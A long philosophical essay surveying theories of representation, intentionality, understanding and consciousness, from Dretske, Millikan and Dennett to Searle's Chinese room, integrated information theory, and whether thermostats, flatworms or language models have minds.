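The guarantee grows only gradually as goals get longer, although this looks like a threshold between one step and two. With two-step goals and an outcome that has an even chance, the estimated probability could be off by as much as 0.71, which is worse than always guessing one half. The guarantee becomes useful only with longer goals. Unlike the good regulator theorem, the result concerns a model that can predict what will happen. It also strengthens the case against the difference being one of aims alone, because it applies to agents that often fail, whereas Wentworth's argument required agents to take the best possible action.

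*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half. It also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Such an agent might reach its goal without being able to tell that it had. If its goals concern only what it can observe, it may not need to know anything about the hidden part.

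The theorem doesn't show how an agent stores its model or whether it uses that model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal, like Block's table of conversations, would satisfy all the theorem's conditions. Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table is infeasible in any complex setting, and that a realistic agent must store general facts, such as that rain makes walking less attractive. Their argument is sound for agents that anyone could build, but it depends on memory limits, which the theorem doesn't include.

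### Machines trained in small steps

Current AI systems show that general reasoning can arise in a machine through gradual adjustment. A language model begins as a network with random connection strengths, and training changes billions of them a little at a time, without anyone installing a module for logic. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, such models had also proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. The same models can also write software and discuss almost any subject.

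Such systems are evidence against the idea that general reasoning needs a special origin, whether or not they understand what they prove. They are weaker evidence about how such reasoning first arose, because they learned from text written by people who could already reason. Besides making them large, their designers added a mechanism called attention, among others, that lets the network relate each word to the others. A model that writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back uses its own text much as a Turing machine uses its tape.

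Gradual training is compatible with both continuity and a threshold, since water also heats gradually before it boils. Some apparent thresholds are only rapid but continuous improvements. Suppose a proof has fifty steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one such proof in 200. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish about 60% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish about 95%. Its reliability on each step has improved smoothly, while long proofs have gone from almost impossible to routine. The device with one pile of notes, by contrast, cannot check whether warm, mild and cold nights have been equally common without a second pile, however reliable it becomes.

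## What makes an internal state be about something

Anything that reasons about cold nights must have internal states that are about cold nights. The nearest thing to such a state in a thermostat is the bend in its metal strip, which changes as the room gets colder. A person in the same room may believe that it is cold. The belief and the bend both depend on the temperature, and both can lead to the heat coming on, so it isn't obvious what the belief has that the bend lacks.

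Being about something differs from ordinary relations in two ways. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that ordinary relations hold only between things that exist, whereas someone can want a two-ton diamond even if none has ever existed. Ordinary relations also hold however people describe the things involved. If a woman is sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler. But she can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

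### Carrying information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a simpler relation that has nothing special to do with minds. Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his definition. A state R indicates a condition C when, under the right background conditions,

P(C given R) = 1

so that R never occurs without C. This needn't be a law of nature. Where only people press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels started pressing them too, it would stop indicating that.

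The bend of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, but so does the length of a steel bridge. If indicating something were enough to be about it, almost everything would be about something.

Dretske still found a little original intentionality in a compass, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* explains. Suppose a friend's house is due north. The needle indicates north, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the house, because it wouldn't turn if the friend moved. So it matters how we describe what the needle indicates, much as it matters with hopes about Jones, and nobody gave the needle this feature. But a compass can't make a mistake. Next to a strong magnet, it correctly indicates the magnet's field. Another course page from the university contrasts this with a person who sees a cow in a field late in the evening and believes it is a horse.

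### A match under the sensor

If someone holds a lit match to a thermostat in a cold room, the strip straightens and the heater turns off. The strip's shape may be an incorrect reading of the room's temperature or a correct reading of the strip's own temperature.

The simplest theory of aboutness, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't explain mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Cats and crumpled paper can both cause this state, so the theory implies that it represents "a cat or crumpled paper" and that the person was right. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to what the state represents. The thermostat could never be wrong either, because its straightened strip would represent "a warm room or a match".

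An internal state may not be about its most common cause. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) discusses circuits in many animals, from fish to people, that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such a pattern usually means another animal is facing the viewer, so the signal amounts to "someone is looking at you". A fish that prepares to flee loses little if the alarm is false, but may die if it ignores a real predator. The signal could therefore be about watchers even if most alarms were false.

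### Dretske on the function of indicating

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Dretske used this feature of functions to explain error. If a state has the function of indicating something, it can fail to do so. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the theory with a rat that can get food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on:

1. Some state in the rat, C, indicates that the light is on.
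2. At first C has nothing to do with pressing the bar. During training C comes to cause pressing, because pressing brings food when the light is on.
3. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light.
4. If C later occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents.

Dretske held that a thermostat's strip also represents the temperature, since indicating it is the strip's function. But the strip got that function from a designer. When a match heats the strip, its reading is wrong if the designer wanted it to indicate the room's temperature, but right if the designer wanted it to protect the thermostat's own wiring from overheating. The rat's state got its function through the rat's own learning, without the experimenter having to decide what the state would mean.

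Dretske described a harder case, in which ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen. Water rich in oxygen is toxic to them, and someone with a bar magnet can kill them by leading them up into it. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the function of the magnets is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Natural selection doesn't settle which function the magnets have, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

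Giving the bacteria a second sense wouldn't settle what their internal state represents. If they also used light to find the mud, the state might represent "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A person can tell that a house is cold from a chill, frost inside the windows, a thermometer or a guest's complaint, and can always learn another sign. Since the list of signs isn't fixed, the belief can't be about that list, and the best candidate is the cold house. Bennett's unity condition relied on similar variety to decide when an animal is wrong.

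The requirement has its own problems. Barry Loewer pointed out that everyone stops learning at death, so the list of signs a person has learned is always finite. Fodor asked when training ends and mistakes become possible, since nothing marks the moment. The requirement also seems to rule out representations that an animal has from birth. Dretske later kept it only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

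Stich doubted that even learning gives a state one definite function. In his example, a dog called Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears his owner, Clyde, fumbling with the lock. Clyde fumbles when he is drunk, which is also when he beats Fido. The dog's state therefore indicates a sound, a drunk owner and a coming beating. Stich found nothing in the notion of function to settle whether Fido would be wrong if Clyde fumbled one night because his hands were cold.

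More observation might help. If Fido came out as soon as he heard a friendly voice, that would suggest the state was about Clyde's mood and not just the sound. Bennett noted that a thermostat gives us no such evidence.

### Millikan on what the state is for

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looked at how a state is used instead of what it indicates. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger. This holds even if most splashes are false alarms, since Millikan requires only that the signal was right often enough to be useful. *Teleosemantics* gives the similar case of monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes, so the calls represent those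 animals.

Millikan applied the same idea inside a single animal. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This helped its ancestors only when the thing was food, so the state that triggers the tongue represents food. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake.

The two theories give these results:

| Case | Dretske | Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| A thermostat with a match under it | Wrong about the room, if that is what the designer had in mind | Wrong about the room, because switching off served its purpose only when the room was warm |
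| A bacterium near a bar magnet | Unclear, because it has only one way to find the mud | Wrong about where the mud is |
| A person by a fire who thinks the whole house is warm | Wrong about the house, because they have learned many ways to tell | Wrong about the house, because the belief guides plans that work only if the house is warm |

On both theories, the thermostat's purpose comes from people. Manufacturers keep making a design because earlier copies kept rooms warm. This resembles natural selection, but it happens only because customers want warm rooms.

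Millikan's theory gives a clear answer about the bacterium but sometimes gives strange ones. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. They enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. The new state helped the kimu only by keeping them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it represents a snorf-free place, not red. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

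Millikan accepted this result, arguing that a state may represent something other than what causes it. That is hard to believe of the kimu, which may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different problem for theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. Perhaps nothing in the world has the sort of colours we seem to see, and so everyone's colour experiences have always been wrong in the same way. These theories can't easily allow this, because they hold that what a state represents depends on what it successfully matched in the past. A thermostat that has always read two degrees too high is a simpler case, because its designer meant it to show the actual temperature, even though it never has.

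*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has found a convincing way to say exactly what such internal states represent. Even so, Dretske and Millikan explain how a physical state can be wrong, which indication alone cannot explain.

### Where Fodor and Adams drew the line

Both theories risk implying that very simple things have representations. Fodor defended a stricter view in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989) explains that he was answering critics who thought his own theory of mind gave no good reason to deny that paper clips have representations.

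Fodor's test is whether a creature can respond to properties that don't appear in laws of nature. Brightness and temperature do appear in them, so a single-celled organism such as *Paramecium* can react to light through a direct physical link, without representing anything. There are no laws of nature about crumpled shirts, which can be any colour and almost any shape, so Fodor thought a creature needed representation to pick them out. By this test, a thermostat, like *Paramecium*, doesn't need representation, because it responds only to temperature.

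The 1989 paper argues that counterexamples leave Fodor's case inconclusive. One is a vending machine that picks out US quarters, although no law of physics mentions them. Few people would say that the machine has a mind. Fodor could answer that it really responds to weight and size. But people recognise crumpled shirts by the light that reaches their eyes, so he needs a way to tell when a creature is responding to the shirt and not just to a pattern of light. That test is circular if it depends on finding out whether the creature represents shirts.

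Fred Adams made a similar case in 2018 against biologists who say that plants and bacteria think. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, Adams holds that real cognition involves representations with three features:

- They are about objects or states of affairs.
- They represent things under a particular aspect, as someone may think of a man as Jones and not as the Mad Strangler.
- They can be wrong.

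Adams compared a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an object. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply that plants do much more than this. The roots of one species turn away from salty soil before they reach it. The leaves of another, *Lavatera cretica*, turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for days when they can't follow the sun. Adams answered that this counts as cognitive anticipation only if it is produced by a mechanism that represents the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that whether plants anticipate is a separate question from how they do it.

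They are right about that, but Adams's requirements concern how the behaviour is produced, and a timer can also turn on a heater before dawn. If someone turned the pot round in the evening, the leaves might face the wrong way at sunrise, and on Millikan's theory the state that guided them would be mistaken. This suggests that the possibility of error doesn't by itself separate people from plants.

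### Flatworms with a two-headed plan

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that flatworms meet Adams's requirements in a basic form. A piece cut from a flatworm normally grows into a complete worm with one head. Biologists found that they could change this by briefly disturbing the electrical signals between the cells. According to the Allen Institute, 25% of the treated worms grew two heads when the biologists cut them up, and 72% grew one. The one-headed worms looked unaffected, but when the biologists cut them up again, the pieces grew into two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before.

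The change in these normal-looking worms didn't show in their tissue structure, molecular markers or stem cell distribution. *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) traces it to a pattern of voltages across the body. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how worms that have already grown two heads keep regrowing two when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues. *Bioelectric networks* adds that experimenters can reset the pattern to one head.

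Levin compares the voltage pattern to a setpoint, and finds something similar in deer. If a deer injures a branch of its antlers, the antlers it grows in later years may have an extra point at the same place, even though the injured antlers have fallen off.

Adams's first requirement is that a representation be about something. The one-headed worm has a state that concerns a body it doesn't have, and may never have if nobody cuts it. That is a good reason to consider the state more than a record of the worm's present shape. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 also has a state that concerns an absent condition. And if the one-headed worms stored a definite plan for two heads, nearly all of their pieces should have grown two. Only about a quarter did, so the stored state may allow either one head or two rather than specify two.

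Representing under an aspect is harder to find. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that the voltage patterns are arbitrary signs, which work only because the cells respond to them in a certain way. That makes the patterns a little like words, but it doesn't show that they present a body in one way rather than another. For example, a two-headed worm has a head at each end, so its pattern might be about the number two or about both ends. An experiment on a piece with three wounds might show which, but only in the way that moving the friend's house shows what a compass indicates. A woman with hopes about Jones has two ways of thinking about him, and may not know that both are about the same man. The flatworm experiments show no sign of anything like this.

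Chis-Ciure and Levin say that cells can err by misreading a pattern and building an abnormal body. But a pattern for two heads works like an instruction. Cells that grow two heads have followed it correctly, and cells that grow something else have failed to carry it out, but the pattern isn't false in either case.

Some signals both report and instruct. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* gives the beaver's splash as an example of these signals, which Millikan calls "push-me pull-me" representations. The flatworm's voltage pattern would be one of them if the worm also used it to keep track of its present shape. But in the altered one-headed worms the pattern does not match the shape, and the worm does nothing about the mismatch until someone cuts it. The flatworms are therefore good evidence that living tissue can store goals, but only weak evidence that it can store anything that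 can be true or false.

### Original and derived intentionality

A critic might object that the thermostat's strip gets any meaning it has only from people. Dennett answered that human thoughts also get their meaning from outside themselves.

Daniel Dennett's example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a coin passes its tests, the machine goes into a state, Q, that means roughly "this is a quarter". If a metal slug puts it into Q, as sometimes happens, that counts as a mistake. Now suppose the machine is moved to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted there between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, so the machine accepts them too. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine to accept balboas, then accepting a balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine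 arrived in Panama by accident, its state has no definite meaning there until somebody puts it to use.

Most philosophers would accept all this about a vending machine. To extend it to people, Dennett imagined someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to look after their body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with other robots, one of which might even persuade it to give up its mission. If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, the same is true of this robot, however clever it is. But Richard Dawkins had described people as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett concluded that our intentionality is also derived, and that natural selection is its source. Dennett and Haugeland compared a shopping list written on paper with one that someone remembers, and argued that the memory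 is no more about the groceries in its own right than the ink is.

Dennett accepted that this conclusion leaves some meanings indeterminate. Natural selection left no record of what each part of an animal is for. If "food" and "small dark thing" fit the frog's history equally well, there is no further fact about which one its signal means, and the same can happen with human thoughts.

Dennett's opponents included Fodor, Dretske, John Searle and Saul Kripke. Much of the resistance came from a feeling Kripke expressed in a discussion of Wittgenstein, that people surely know directly what they mean by "plus" and don't have to form a hypothesis about it. The strength of that feeling isn't much of an argument, since people can also be confident and wrong about why they did something.

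A better defence is that derived aboutness, like that of a printed word, comes from somebody's thoughts. Natural selection has no thoughts, and Dennett himself insisted that it has no foresight and represents nothing. So if it produced creatures whose states are about things, that aboutness did not come from any earlier aboutness, just as a fire can make heat from cold wood. In that sense, human thoughts can have original intentionality even though they have an evolutionary history, and many followers of Dretske and Millikan understand them this way.

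Dennett replied that the intentionality of natural selection is as real as ours, and that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it does. But this stretches "intentionality" to cover a process that represents nothing, and thoughts still differ from words in not depending on readers for their meaning. His claim about the missing manual holds up better, because a thought may owe nothing to any other mind and still have no perfectly exact meaning.

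Unlike the vending machine, a person can also notice a mistake and correct it. An American tourist in Panama may take a quarter-balboa for a U.S. quarter, but can then read the writing on it and change their mind, while the machine has no way to detect that it is in Panama.

Even on Dretske's view, that is not a permanent difference between people and artifacts. He told Dennett that a new artifact couldn't have original intentionality but could acquire some by learning. Dennett thought learning couldn't be so special, because natural selection also works by trial and error, only over many generations. If Dretske is right, a thermostat that learned by itself that a certain draught comes before a cold night would have a state whose function didn't come from a designer. But it would still use that state to keep the house at a temperature someone else had chosen.

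## Whether following a program amounts to understanding

Dretske and Dennett disagreed about how an artifact could come to have thoughts of its own, but neither ruled it out. The American philosopher John Searle didn't either. He denied only that a machine could understand anything just by running the right program.

His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined doing the computer's job himself:

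1. He sits locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese.
2. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and identify each symbol by its shape alone.
3. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers.
4. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

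The people outside also send in stories in English, and he answers questions about them in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by the Russian writer Anatoly Mickevich, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

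In 1984 Searle restated his argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they deal with the shapes of symbols and not their meanings.
2. Minds have contents that mean something.
3. Form by itself is not enough for meaning.

It follows that a program by itself is not enough for a mind. The room is meant to support the third premise, but several critics have questioned how much the first premise proves. A thermostat that follows the rule "heat on below 19 degrees" warms a house, which the printed rule cannot do by itself. Similarly, a program in a book is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts act on one another and sometimes on the world.

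### Searle against McCarthy

In the same paper, Searle attacked McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal" on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If the thermostat had them, he thought, telephones and adding machines would too. Mind would then be everywhere, and strong AI could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

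McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machines. In his view, a machine qualifies only if ascribing beliefs that meet his criteria is the best way to express what somebody knows about the machine. He said thermostats sometimes qualify, but telephones, light switches and calculators don't.

McCarthy is right that his theory doesn't erase the distinction between thermostats and people. Physicists say that even ice contains heat, and they can still tell ice from steam. Likewise, someone who attributes three beliefs to a thermostat and an enormous number to a person can still tell them apart. But this doesn't show that the thermostat has any beliefs, and McCarthy's own test counts against it, because the rule for its switch is usually all that anyone needs to know.

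Searle also argued that people say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold because they built it for a purpose of their own, and that the remark is really about that purpose. He added that even if some future science put thermostats and people on a single scale, people would still have beliefs in the present sense of the word, and thermostats wouldn't. He may be right about the word, but having beliefs in that sense could still mean only being high on the scale.

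### Whether the whole room understands

The most common reply to the Chinese room is that Searle is only one part of a system, along with the rule book, the notes and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger", so he concluded that the system wouldn't understand Chinese either.

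A person who follows a program for conversing in Chinese may not understand the language, but that doesn't show that the process he carries out doesn't understand it. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve them. McCarthy compared Searle's case to Jekyll and Hyde. Hyde carries out a process in his head, Jekyll, which holds the conversation. Hyde doesn't know Chinese, but Jekyll may. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), McCarthy accuses Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that it is interpreting. Computers often use one program to run another, and the two can have very different abilities.

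Suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be Searle's height or what he ate. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with different memories and opinions from Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether that someone exists.

The reply therefore shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand", but it doesn't show that the system understands. Searle made this point in a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but said that nobody had explained how the whole could attach meaning to any of its symbols.

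Searle also thought it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese. Dennett objected that the phrase hides how large the system would have to be, and suggested imagining a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Even that may be too small. A language model with 100 billion adjustable connection strengths does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word it writes. A man doing one operation a second would need more than 600,000 years to produce a 100-word answer. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a process could understand.

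### How many meanings the symbols could have

In an article for *Scientific American*, Searle argued that the symbols in the room have no meaning of their own because people can give them any meaning they like. The man could treat them as chess moves, and an onlooker could treat them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, answered by returning to codebreaking, which he had earlier compared to ascribing beliefs.

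There are about 4 × 10^26 ciphers that replace each letter of the alphabet with another, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1, because the letters around it make it easy to guess. Each letter of the coded message therefore supplies about 3.7 bits towards identifying the cipher, so about 24 letters are needed. McCarthy's figure was about 20 letters, beyond which there is generally only one solution. A similar constraint applies to an onlooker who reads Chinese text as being about the stock market. If the character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM every time it appears, and the reading soon breaks down.

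McCarthy is right that the symbols don't fit just any interpretation. A critic can still reply that a coded letter has only one solution because its writer meant something by it, and that the envelope carrying the letter doesn't understand it. McCarthy's better suggestion was to look inside the system. If only one set of beliefs and goals made sense of both its internal states and its behaviour, he thought, our evidence that Searle knows English would be no better than our evidence that the system understands.

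### The robot and the water pipes

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera and arms, so it can see hamburgers and cook them. Searle answered that he could run the robot's program too. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know that, and they would be meaningless squiggles to him. He added that people who make this reply give up strong AI, because they make understanding depend on more than a program.

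Searle is right about strong AI, but his other answer to the robot reply again relies on what the man in the room knows, which the systems reply has already shown to be poor evidence. Fodor objected that even if a little man with a rule book is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, another sort might work. Dretske's and Millikan's theories describe some candidates. In both, a state can come to be about hamburgers through a history of dealing with them, and a robot could have such a history. Of the three replies, the robot reply best explains how a machine could understand, provided its supporters stop claiming that the program alone is enough.

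A connection to the world isn't enough for understanding by itself either. A thermostat has a connection that the sealed room lacks, because its strip responds to the temperature and its switch changes it. But the thermostat can't draw a conclusion from the cold or answer a question about it.

In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had a man look up which valves to turn until Chinese answers came out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce meaning.

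Searle's water-pipe argument is weaker than his original Chinese room argument. In the original, he could at least report that he didn't understand Chinese, but here he relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Gottfried Leibniz had a similar feeling about a thinking machine the size of a mill, where a visitor would see only parts pushing one another. But a visitor walking around inside a real brain wouldn't see any understanding either.

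Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same jobs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. As with the heap of sand, there needn't be a particular chip that makes the difference. This is a problem for Searle's view because nobody, apparently including the person, would be able to tell that anything had been lost.

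### What the brain's causal powers could be

Searle claimed that people and thermostats differ in kind, but he attributed the difference to physical causes rather than a soul. He said that brains are machines, and that "only a machine could think". He allowed that artificial neurons might produce understanding, or that Martians might have it with a different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

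Dennett asked what those causal powers do. According to him, Searle had admitted that a computer, or even a contraption of beer cans, could in principle control a human body exactly as a brain does. The missing powers would then make no difference to anything the body did, including what it said about its own thoughts and feelings. Dennett argued that if the powers are physical, they should have effects an outsider could detect.

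Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed but work on different principles. That is true, and Block's table of conversations also shows that good behaviour can have the wrong causes. But an engineer can open a locomotive and check for steam, whereas Searle couldn't say what to check for because he admitted he didn't know how the brain produces meaning.

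Neuroscientists could make some progress by finding out which processes occur when people consciously understand a sentence and not otherwise. They could then look for the same processes in a machine. This would show whether the machine works as people do, but not whether a different process could produce understanding just as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection couldn't have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation, because predators and mates would respond to both in the same way. Evolution might still have produced real understanding as a side effect, just as blood is red only because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red.

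### Language models

Schank's team wrote its program's knowledge of restaurants by hand. Nobody scripts a language model's answers about hamburgers, and they often surprise its makers. This makes it harder to maintain, as Searle did, that a computer's apparent understanding exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. But the model learned from text written by people who understood hamburgers, so the meaning of its answers may still come from those people.

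Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has long defended the Chinese room argument, applied its conclusion to ChatGPT in *Language writ large* (2025). He argued that ChatGPT doesn't understand, because it lacks the direct connection through senses and movement that ties people's words to things. He admitted that its abilities had surprised him, and suggested that regularities in language might partly make up for the missing connection.

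The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what language models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing it implies believing it, so the models have beliefs and understanding. They reject the objection that a model is just a machine for predicting words, since a low-level description of a brain would also leave out beliefs.

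Searle would object at the first step that the man in the room only hands over symbols that other people take for answers. Harnad's objection is easier to test, because engineers can try to supply what he says is missing. Many models now process images as well as text, and some control robots. If such models came to use words for things they had handled, Harnad would have much less reason to deny that they understand.

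Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help settle the question. The encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The man in Searle's room would likewise hand out the Chinese for "of course I understand", or for a denial, if the rules told him to.

The encyclopedia concludes that if a system used language as well as people do in every situation, "real" understanding would be undetectable and would add nothing to the purposes for which people use language. A patient who wanted a diagnosis could ignore the dispute, but it would still matter to someone who wanted to know whether a friend had felt anything while listening to them.

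### Whether experience is the real divide

By 2010 Searle was describing his Chinese room argument as showing that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or intentionality. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky had noticed much earlier that the argument works equally well for a state that isn't about anything, such as vague anxiety. If the rules produce the conversation of a vaguely anxious person, it is hard to believe that either the man or the room feels anxious. This suggests that much of the thought experiment's appeal comes from doubts about experience, and that it shows less about meaning than it seems to.

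Someone may also understand a question without having the matching conscious experience. The encyclopedia describes a person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but consciously experiences understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this person always gave the right answers and acted on them sensibly, it would be odd to say that they had misunderstood, even though their experience was wrong.

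If experience is what divides people from thermostats, we need a reason to think thermostats have none. Chalmers found one surprisingly hard to give. A philosopher had offered a small neural network as a model of consciousness, and Chalmers responded in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* by asking what it is like to be a thermostat. Dogs apparently have experiences without being able to report them, and perhaps without thinking about them. After considering how people see colours, he thought the essential thing might be that a process draws distinctions and uses them to control behaviour, as a thermostat does with hot and cold.

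In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers speculatively proposed that information has two aspects, one physical and one experienced. A thermostat might then have a very simple experience, or at least some ingredient of experience. Chalmers didn't think this would amount to a mind in the usual sense, and he expected very few things that have experiences to qualify as agents or persons. He also allowed that some further condition might rule thermostats out, and he didn't know whether a thermostat would feel anything while its state stayed the same.

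People don't feel their pupils narrow in bright light, which is an obvious difficulty for the principle because the response involves a distinction that controls behaviour. Chalmers answers that the experience in such cases may belong to another subject within the same brain. Nobody can disprove that, which also makes it hard to see what could count against the principle. The step from dogs to ever simpler systems is also weak evidence, because experience could stop below some threshold of complexity.

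Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, sets a stricter condition. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. To find Φ, one considers each way of splitting the parts into two groups and blocking all effects of one group on the other, then picks the split that disrupts the system least. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Blocking the effects in either direction changes what the pair will do, so Φ is above zero. If the second switch copies the first but never affects it, blocking effects from the second to the first changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

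According to integrated information theory, anything with a Φ above zero has some experience, unless a larger system containing it or a smaller one within it has a higher Φ. Even a two-part light detector can qualify if its parts affect each other. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the strip moves the switch but the switch doesn't move the strip, so the device alone has a Φ of zero. But the switch controls the boiler, whose heat eventually reaches the strip, so the thermostat, boiler and room together might have a tiny Φ.

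In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a big enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory. The theory also implies that an ordinary computer simulating a whole human brain would have almost no experience, because Φ depends on how the computer's own circuits affect one another, not on what they simulate.

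Chalmers and Tononi therefore both allow for experience with hardly any intelligence, and Tononi also allows for the reverse. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, so he can accept very capable machines that feel nothing. If one of these theories is right, experience may distinguish people from thermostats, but it doesn't explain why people are so much better at solving problems, since a thermostat that felt a faint chill would still have no way to borrow dry wood.

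## Living organisation and goals of one's own

A thermostat's setpoint matters to the people who live in the house, but the device will last just as long if they turn it down to 5 degrees or switch it off. A bacterium, by contrast, dies if it stops finding food. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that the bacterium has goals of its own, while the thermostat only serves people's goals. On this view, the important line separates living things, including both people and bacteria, from ordinary machines.

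### Kant's tree and Jonas's critique

Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't repair itself or replace a missing part. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant called something a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself, with parts that produce and sustain one another. He thought people can't make sense of organisms without judging them as if they had purposes, but he didn't claim to have proved that nature has purposes.

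Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo has a sensor, a motor and a link between them. Jonas argued that an animal also has needs, because its metabolism must keep replacing the matter in its body. An organism ceases to exist if this process stops, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off.

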